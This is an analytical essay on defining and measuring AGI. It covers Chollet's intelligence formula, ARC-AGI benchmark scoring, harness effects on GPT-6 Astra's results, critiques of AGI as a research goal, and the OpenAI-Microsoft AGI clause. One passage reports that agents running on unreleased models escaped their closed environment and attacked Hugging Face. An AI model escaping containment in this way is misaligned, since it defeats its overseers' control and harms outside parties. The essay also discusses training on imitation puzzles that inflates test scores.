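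Intelligence = average of [generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Priors are the share of a task's solution the system had before it started, and experience is the relevant information it receives during practice. Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the practice examples do not determine. If practice covers every case that comes up later, the difficulty is zero, and even a perfect score adds nothing to the system's measured intelligence. The full formula also gives more weight to valuable skills and averages over different courses of training.

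Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6. The first had priors of 0.1 and needed experience of 0.2, so its result is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The second had priors of 0.5 and needed experience of 0.7, so its result is 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. A leveled scale would rate them equally on this task, while Chollet's formula rates the first four times as high.

By this definition, giving a system more knowledge relevant to a task makes its success at that task less impressive, even though the system becomes more useful. An employer might not care whether the system's skill comes from that knowledge or from efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence consists only of that.

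### From grids to games

Chollet published the first version of his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside his definition. Each task shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The tasks require only "Core Knowledge", such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist, so people and machines should need the same priors. Giving only a few examples per task limits experience, and using a different rule for each task is supposed to make memorization useless.

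The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, has since released two more versions. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the latest one, describes all three.

| Version | Task | Typical human time | Early AI results |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from pairs of grids | 30 seconds | About 20% for the winner of a 2020 contest |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Same format, but with several steps or rules combined | 5 minutes | 0% for plain language models, single digits for reasoning systems |
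| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Learn an unexplained game by playing it | 8 minutes | 0.50% for the best leading model |

The 2020 winner searched by brute force through combinations of operations its designers had written by hand, rather than learning efficiently. Language models then improved very little on ARC-AGI-1 as developers made them larger, until OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering. ARC Prize regards this as the test's main success, because the test detected a new ability that larger models alone had not produced.

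ARC Prize (2025) describes the tests as "easy for humans, hard for AI". Because the designers choose tasks that current systems fail, a score of 5 percent on a new version does not mean that a system is 5 percent of the way to AGI. ARC Prize says the series measures a "residual gap" between AI and people, and that each new version must change as that gap changes.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the earlier format with interactive games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and has at most seven actions, such as pressing a key or selecting a cell. No one explains the controls, the rules or what counts as winning, so the player has to explore, build a model of how the game works, infer the goal and plan a way to reach it. Aguilera Briones points out that Chollet's definition leaves open whether following prompts is enough for intelligence or whether a system must set its own goals. The games test part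 of the ability to set goals, although the prompt tells the model that its goal is to win.

### How ARC-AGI-3 compares actions

The score depends on how many actions a system takes to finish each level the first time it sees the game. Actions spent on exploring count the same as actions spent on carrying out a plan, while reasoning between actions is free. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its score for the level is:

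*S* = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

To penalize trial and error more heavily, ARC Prize squares the ratio of the baseline's action count to the system's. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1 percent. Later levels count for more because they combine what the player should have learned earlier. In a five-level game, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

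Suppose a system matches the baseline on the first two levels, takes twice as many actions on the next two, and never finishes the fifth. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25 + 5 × 0)/15, or 32 percent, although it finished four levels out of five. The overall result is the average over all games.

The ceiling of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from dominating a game's score, but the paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a level, which is 1.15², or 132 percent, in the formula and 115 percent in the text. In either case, a game's total cannot exceed 100 percent, but levels scored above 100 percent can make up for weaker ones. With the formula's maximum, a system that reached the ceiling on the first four levels could take 68 percent more actions than the baseline on the hardest level and still get full marks. With the text's maximum, it could take only about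 20 percent more.

To save money, testers stop a model once it has used five times the baseline on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect of this limit negligible. That claim is reasonable for strong systems, since a level completed in more than five times the baseline would earn less than 4 percent anyway. But a model that would have finished every level in six times the baseline gets zero instead of 2.8 percent, which is more than five times the best score at launch.

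### What "humans score 100%" means

Ten members of the public tried each game in the test, and ARC Prize (2026) kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its announcement that "Humans score 100%" therefore does not mean that a typical person finishes every game. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, so people who got stuck do not affect it.

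A typical person therefore scores well below 100. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI benefits from a low human score, but the selection rule makes a score far below 100 plausible. ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that scores 60 percent could fall short of this standard and still learn the games better than most of the people who tried them.

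### GPT-6 Astra and the harness

When the test launched in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among leading models, at 0.50 percent. With five levels per game, a model could score about that much by matching people on the introductory level of four of the 55 games used to test leading models and finishing no other levels.

By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8 percent. OpenAI found this surprisingly low and blamed the harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. Sol then had to work out the game again with only a record of its moves and brief notes. In long conversations, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI reran the 25 public games, keeping the private reasoning and replacing deletion with "compaction", which summarizes earlier parts of a long conversation. Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it used about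 a sixth as much output text.

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses in September. The Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses context-management features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six reasoning-effort settings.

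| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The headline figure of 99.9 percent is the best of six attempts, but this hardly matters because the worst was 96.7 percent. The harness affected the score far more than reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, and it also cost less to run.

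Astra's 62.7 percent is the score to use for comparing models, since all of them face the same interface. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports instead compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like rise is from 7.8 to 62.7 percent. The rise also appears large when both models can use their memory, since Sol scored 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and compaction, on public games that are easier than the ones in Astra's test.

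The 99.9 percent figure is better evidence of what Astra can do when deployed as OpenAI intends. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that rival developers cannot use the adapter. According to TNW, however, the adapter relies on documented features available to any developer building on OpenAI's models. Other companies would need equivalents for their own models. TNW also reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent without a harness and cleared every level with one built by Nvidia.

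ARC Prize had originally planned to keep special harnesses off its official leaderboard because a harness can supply strategy that the model should work out itself. Researchers at Duke University built one after studying three public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. Much of that gain came from the researchers' strategy, not from the model's ability to learn. The Provider Adapter manages memory without supplying a strategy for these games, so this objection applies much less to it. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses separately because they measure different things.

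Memory is arguably part of what the test should measure. People remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a harness that discards a model's reasoning puts the model at a disadvantage compared with them. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. That demand is reasonable, but it is harder than what ARC Prize asked of its human testers.

### Fewer actions at a higher price

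With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Leading models tended either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines even after machines could finish the games. If this pattern continues, counting actions will add less to a count of finished levels than the designers hoped.

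Astra's efficiency also depends on which resource one counts. Its run at 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempt, plus $5 if they finished. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on these tests, found that systems of similar accuracy could differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Chollet's 2019 paper also discusses efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, but ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency only by the number of actions. A system can reduce that number by thinking for much longer before each move.

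### Why ARC Prize does not call the result AGI

ARC Prize says Astra represents meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim that it is AGI. Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When the foundation launched the test, it likewise said that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Semafor's headline, *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, gave a different impression, but Chollet reportedly claimed only that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress.

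A system that cannot learn ARC Prize's games cannot acquire every skill that people can, so a low score under fair conditions is evidence against AGI. A high score removes that evidence but leaves all other skills untested. ARC Prize notes that its games are closed-ended and deterministic, meaning each has a fixed goal and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A new employee, by contrast, may have to decide which problem to work on while customers and colleagues respond unpredictably. The foundation is considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

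### Whether small games sample generality

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out language, numbers, recognizable pictures and cultural conventions to equalize the prior knowledge of people and AI systems. This makes the comparison fairer but excludes much of what people learn, such as a second language or how to calm an angry customer. Aguilera Briones warns that the approach may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

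ARC Prize tried to make the games differ. It compared each pair and considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and still be at least 50 percent shorter than two separate solutions combined. This is a practical check on variety within the collection, but 135 games can all pass it and still cover a small part of human learning.

Other tests give mixed evidence. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the Intelligence Index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the same as the model it replaced, so a huge gain at learning games came with no overall gain on that index. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks. But Astra set a record on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Chollet could reply that most benchmarks reward existing knowledge, so scores on them need not rise with scores on a test of learning. If so, however, a higher ARC-AGI-3 score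 is not a safe basis for predicting how well a system will do at ordinary work.

It is also unclear how much of the score reflects learning, because the obstacle may be perception, as with the enlarged ARC puzzles. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (November 2026) argues that results on ARC-AGI-3 depend on perception rather than planning. ARC Prize had ruled out perception as the limiting factor because Claude Opus 4.6 did well on one game with the Duke harness. That result shows the model could interpret that game's grid, but the model scored zero on another game under both conditions, and perception may have been the obstacle there.

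### Training on similar puzzles

A developer can prepare for a test of learning without seeing its private tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent and solve more puzzles of the same kind, keep the solutions that a program confirms, train the model on the reasoning that produced them, and repeat. After millions of such puzzles, little in the real test would be new to the model. The team that won the 2025 contest reached 24 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with a fairly small model, partly by training it on artificial puzzles.

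ARC Prize believes something like this happened to both earlier versions, whether developers intended it or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt represented colors only as numbers and did not mention ARC. The model nevertheless wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which matches ARC's color code. This is good evidence that its training data included ARC material, but not of how much that material helped.

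In Chollet's terms, training on similar games moves the practice to before the test, where it isn't measured. A system that has already played a million such games may need very few actions in the test, and its score will look the same as that of a system that learned from scratch. The training could still produce a real gain if it taught the system to explore and test ideas in general. Evaluators could check whether the improvement carried over to quite different learning tasks.

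The third version makes this kind of preparation harder. Only 25 of its 135 games are public, and the private games are more difficult and share few mechanics with the public ones. ARC Prize also excludes systems built specially for the games from its official leaderboard. However, it tests commercial models through their developers' servers, so it cannot directly check whether a developer trained a model on thousands of imitation games.

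### Measuring what a system already knows

Chollet's formula requires a number for priors. If *H*(solution) is the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and *H*(solution | system) is the length of the shortest program that does so with the system's initial state available as a resource, then:

Priors = [*H*(solution) − *H*(solution | system)] ÷ *H*(solution)

If a task needs a program of 1,000 bits and the system's existing knowledge reduces that to 300, the system's priors for that task are 0.7. No general procedure can calculate these lengths, and the same is true of universal intelligence. An analyst can estimate them by looking for short programs, but a better search might always find a shorter one. For a language model with billions of parameters, nobody knows how to search well enough to make the estimate useful.

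ARC therefore controls the priors that a task requires, but does not measure the ones a system has. This works only if the test-takers know nothing relevant beyond Core Knowledge, because practice may make a task much easier even if it can be solved without special knowledge.

Experiments on training would be more informative. To estimate how much practice with puzzles and games contributes, a researcher could train two otherwise identical models, one with such material in its data and one without, and compare how many actions each needs to learn a new game. This is feasible for small models but would be extremely expensive for one like Astra, and outsiders do not control its training data.

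The same difficulty applies to the human testers. ARC Prize says they had no task-specific training, but they were adults with years of experience moving objects, following rules and, in many cases, playing video games. If that experience is included, people are less efficient learners than the action counts suggest. If it is excluded as background that any player may bring, a model's developer can ask why the model's training should count against it.

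## AGI as a contested term: who sets the threshold

Whether a model's training should count against it, when a person's upbringing does not count against her, depends on what people want an intelligence test to reward, and more test results cannot decide that. Aguilera Briones compares AGI with concepts from politics, art and morality, such as democracy, that the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested. Calling a country a democracy praises it as well as describing it, so people who agree on how a country runs its elections may still disagree about whether it is a democracy. Calling something intelligent also praises it, so Aguilera Briones expects that evidence about what AI systems can do will not settle the dispute over AGI.

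This prediction would not apply to a system that met every definition anyone took seriously, because nobody would need to choose between them. The choice matters for systems that meet some definitions and fail others, as the leading models of 2026 seem to.

### The case against AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* that the field should not organize itself around AGI. They describe six traps that lead researchers to choose poor goals, and they think talk of AGI makes each one worse.

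| Trap | What goes wrong | The part AGI plays |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use one word for different goals | News reports and papers repeat claims about AGI without examining what the word means |
| Supercharging bad science | Vague ideas lead to claims that nothing could refute | Researchers can interpret many results as support after the fact |
| Presuming value-neutrality | People present a political or ethical choice as a technical one | Formal definitions such as universal intelligence do not examine the values behind them |
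| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goals researchers adopt | OpenAI's charter makes economic value the test |
| Generality debt | Researchers rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone hard decisions | Most papers never define "generality" |
| Normalized exclusion | Affected people and other disciplines have no say | A few companies with huge computing budgets set goals for systems meant to serve everyone |

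Generality debt matters most for leveled scales. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system can do and its capacity to be trained for any task. A system that does 1,000 tasks but cannot learn another is more general in the first sense than one that does ten and can learn the rest, but less general in the second. Someone has to decide which kind is worth having, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to define specific, measurable properties before arguing that any is desirable.

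They recommend pursuing many specific goals and having a wider group of people choose them, including users, data annotators and experts from other fields. This could mean spreading computing power across several lines of research instead of devoting most of it to AGI. If the field insists on one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That goal is at least as contested as AGI, but they think democratic deliberation could give it legitimacy, and researchers already have methods for checking whether a technology meets people's needs.

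They also consider whether a better definition of AGI would solve the problem. They credit Morris and colleagues with separating disagreements about goals, predictions and risks, and concede that such work might avoid some of the traps. They mainly reply that people adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the field, which conflicts with having many goals. This counts against AGI as an ambition but much less against a scale that describes systems, since meteorologists can rate hurricanes without wanting stronger ones. They also reply that the word encourages hype however carefully researchers define it. This second objection does apply to scales, because a label such as "Emerging AGI" still contains the word.

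### Whether AGI is a milestone

In *AGI is not a milestone* (AI Snake Oil, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if a company declared that it had built AGI, businesses and governments would have no reason to change their plans. They contrast AGI with the first atomic bomb, which was a milestone because its explosion was unmistakable and the weapon soon affected the war. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither unmistakable nor quick to have such an effect.

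They divide definitions into three kinds and find a serious flaw in each:

- **Effects on the world.** These depend on society as well as on the system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients.
- **Internal workings.** Researchers cannot easily observe whether a system understands or reasons as people do, and systems can pass behavioral tests such as Turing's without being humanlike inside.
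- **Behavior in tests.** Developers can improve benchmark scores without making a system more useful.

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability, which belongs to a system, from power, which depends on what people let the system do. They expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy, as electricity did, and think people can keep even very capable systems under supervision.

An incident in the summer of 2026 somewhat weakens the last part of this argument. According to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, hundreds of agents running on unreleased models escaped their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, an outside software platform. Nobody had given the agents that power, and the attack did not depend on businesses adopting the technology.

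But the same events support what Narayanan and Kapoor say about the label. OpenAI rated Astra's cybersecurity skills "critical" and limited access to them without having to decide whether Astra was AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would prefer this approach, which ties a safeguard to a specific threshold. However, splitting AGI into narrower thresholds still leaves the question of who sets them. Aguilera Briones notes that OpenAI's leadership makes the final decisions under its safety framework, with advice from an internal group.

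### A framework for judging definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a way to judge definitions of AGI by whether independent evaluators could use them to settle a public claim. The framework rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. **Testability:** whether competent evaluators could turn it into a test and agree on the result.
2. **Generality:** whether it requires a range of abilities fixed in advance, or success in unfamiliar conditions.
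3. **Autonomy:** whether it states if a system must set its own goals. Either answer earns a high rating.
4. **Comparison:** whether it specifies the people or standard that a system has to match.
5. **Stability:** whether results keep the same meaning over time.

Aguilera Briones applied the criteria to five families of definition, using one example of each. To demonstrate the framework, Aguilera Briones then considered whether each family would support a typical claim from 2023 to 2025, that AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks.

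| Family and example | Testability | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Does the claim succeed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task performance (a composite of common definitions) | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic (OpenAI's charter) | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Unclear without evidence that AI can replace workers broadly |
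| Leveled (Levels of AGI) | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No, the systems are only Emerging |
| Psychometric (*A Definition of AGI*) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, because of gaps such as long-term memory |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No, the best entry in a 2025 contest scored 24% |

The claim that a system outperforms a well-educated adult at *many* tasks combines the comparison group used in the psychometric family with the standard used in the performance family. A system could meet that standard and still remember nothing from the previous day, whereas *A Definition of AGI* requires it to match a well-educated adult in every domain, including memory. Someone who hears "well-educated adult" may assume that the claim meets this stricter requirement.

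Aguilera Briones does not add up the ratings, for much the same reason that an evaluator should not average a system's levels. Some of the definitions can be ranked without a total. The economic definition rates at least as high as the performance definition on every criterion, and the psychometric, learning and Levels of AGI definitions all rate at least as high as the economic one. But Levels of AGI rates higher than the psychometric and learning definitions on autonomy and lower on testability and comparison, so choosing between it and those two requires weighting the criteria.

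The weights could be different for purposes other than settling public claims. Aguilera Briones points out that people who only need a common vocabulary can tolerate some vagueness, and that a regulator who wants early warning may accept false alarms.

The verdicts also rest on evidence from 2024 and 2025. Astra has since scored close to 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with OpenAI's memory features, so a low score on an ARC test is no longer a good reason to reject the claim for the newest models. New evidence can change the judgment of whether a model meets a given definition, but it can't settle which definition to use.

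The second part of the framework is an audit of who wrote a definition, who gains from how it is applied, who certifies that a system meets it, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may revise the definition. Aguilera Briones does not score the answers, since a definition can be correct even if its author profits from it. In the audit of OpenAI's charter, Aguilera Briones notes that the company could gain either way, since announcing AGI may attract investors and denying it may avoid regulation.

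Aguilera Briones alone chose the definitions, wrote the claim and assigned all the ratings. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this, discloses that adoption of the framework would bring its author professional benefits, and invites others to repeat the scoring. Some ratings could easily change. For example, the psychometric definition is rated high on testability because it draws on standardized tests, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect different people to reach different scores for the same model. An independent rater might reasonably rate its testability as partial.

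### The arrival claims of September 2026

*OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Brockman said that models were solving 100-year-old mathematics problems and could speed up the economy. These examples come closest to the performance family, but he didn't specify a set of tasks or a comparison group.

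Brockman did not rely on the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires AI to outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's test of such work. Live Science reports that Astra ranked well below its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval. This ranking does not refute Brockman, because it compares models with each other and the charter compares AI with humans. But it is a poor basis for saying that Astra crossed a threshold Sol had not.

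Jensen Huang declared, "AGI has arrived!" He had said much the same in March, according to The Blaze's *OpenAI's newest model is all techies want* (2026), reasoning that AI models could build a business and make money. This criterion is economic but far weaker than the charter's, since a person can run a profitable business without outperforming others at most kinds of work. If AGI had arrived by March, Astra cannot have brought it in September, so Huang and Brockman may have been using different thresholds. Huang's company also sells the chips that developers use to train most leading models.

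Other leaders at OpenAI were more cautious. Days before the launch, the chief executive, Sam Altman, called AGI at best "a very poorly defined term" and said he had been about to call it an irrelevant marketing term. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described Astra as a milestone on the way to "personal AGI".

The critics objected for different reasons. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University questioned the evidence because OpenAI had changed several published results after the launch, including Astra's reported rate of invented facts, which it cut from 4.2 to 2.0 percent and then restored. ARC Prize stood by its test results but denied that they established AGI. Siegler rejected the term "AGI" as marketing. Better records would address Reuel and Hardy's objection but not Siegler's.

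No outside body had to approve Greg Brockman's claim that AGI has arrived. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American review Brockman cited is voluntary and does not amount to clearance, and that Europe has no check before release.

Brockman did present his view as personal, and he said people looking back in a couple of years might date AGI to about this time. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can identify AGI only in retrospect. But nobody can yet test a prediction about what people will say later.

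### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For several years, Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early.

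The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague for its contract with Microsoft. According to documents reported in 2024, the companies agreed in 2023 that AGI would require systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit, the most that OpenAI's earliest investors could receive. Profit is easier to check than intelligence, but it also depends on competition. A system whose owner had few rivals could pass this test, while a more capable one failed because competitors had pushed prices down.

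In October 2025, the companies announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They rewrote the terms again on April 27, 2026. The table combines the October terms, as OpenAI and Willison give them, with those in OpenAI's 2026 announcement.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Until 2032, but exclusive only until AGI | Until 2032, not exclusive |
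| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of technical progress |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or until 2030, whichever comes first | Not mentioned |

Willison concludes that the clause no longer applies, and in September Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". The payments and the main license therefore no longer depend on AGI. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) says the panel no longer exists either, but the April announcement does not mention the panel, so this remains unconfirmed.

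Tech Trenches counts 129 days between the new terms and Brockman's welcome to the AGI era, and suggests that financial interests changed how OpenAI uses the word. The timing is weak evidence of a motive. Under the October terms, a verified declaration of AGI would have ended OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI had more to gain from declaring AGI before April than after. The April change did remove a reason to submit the claim to experts.

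Aguilera Briones argues that Microsoft and OpenAI could renegotiate a threshold that no longer suited them, but a country that writes someone else's definition into its laws may not be able to. The 19 Latin American countries in one index produce about 6.6 percent of world output but receive about 1.12 percent of investment in AI. They also have little influence over the definitions that leading laboratories adopt.

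### Measuring a contested idea by convention

People can usefully measure something without agreeing on what it is. Suppose one statistical office counts households as poor if their income is below 60 percent of the median, and another if it is below a fixed sum that covers food and rent. If every income doubles while prices stay the same, the first will report no change in poverty and the second may report a large fall. Neither office has settled what poverty is, but anyone who knows both rules can interpret both figures, and a government can plan with them.

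A convention for AGI could work the same way. Evaluators might agree to use "Competent AGI" for a system that matches the median skilled adult on 90 percent of a published list of tasks. People who thought the list too narrow or the share too low could object and still check whether a system had met the threshold. A shared convention would also let auditors in different countries use one standard, and small countries would not have to write their own. Aguilera Briones accepts these benefits, provided that a country can challenge the standard and refuse later revisions.

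Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not object to contested ideas as such. They cite work arguing that disagreement about privacy is useful because it lets the idea adapt to new technology, and note that researchers have several incompatible mathematical definitions of fairness. A stated convention would address their complaint that people discuss AGI as if they all meant the same thing. It would do less to reduce hype, since headline writers can use the word without mentioning the convention.

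The comparison with poverty also depends on the offices publishing the rule before they collect the data and continuing the old series when they change the rule. It helps if they have nothing to sell that depends on the result. When OpenAI launched Astra, it had a published rule in its charter, but it presented no test of the model against that rule.
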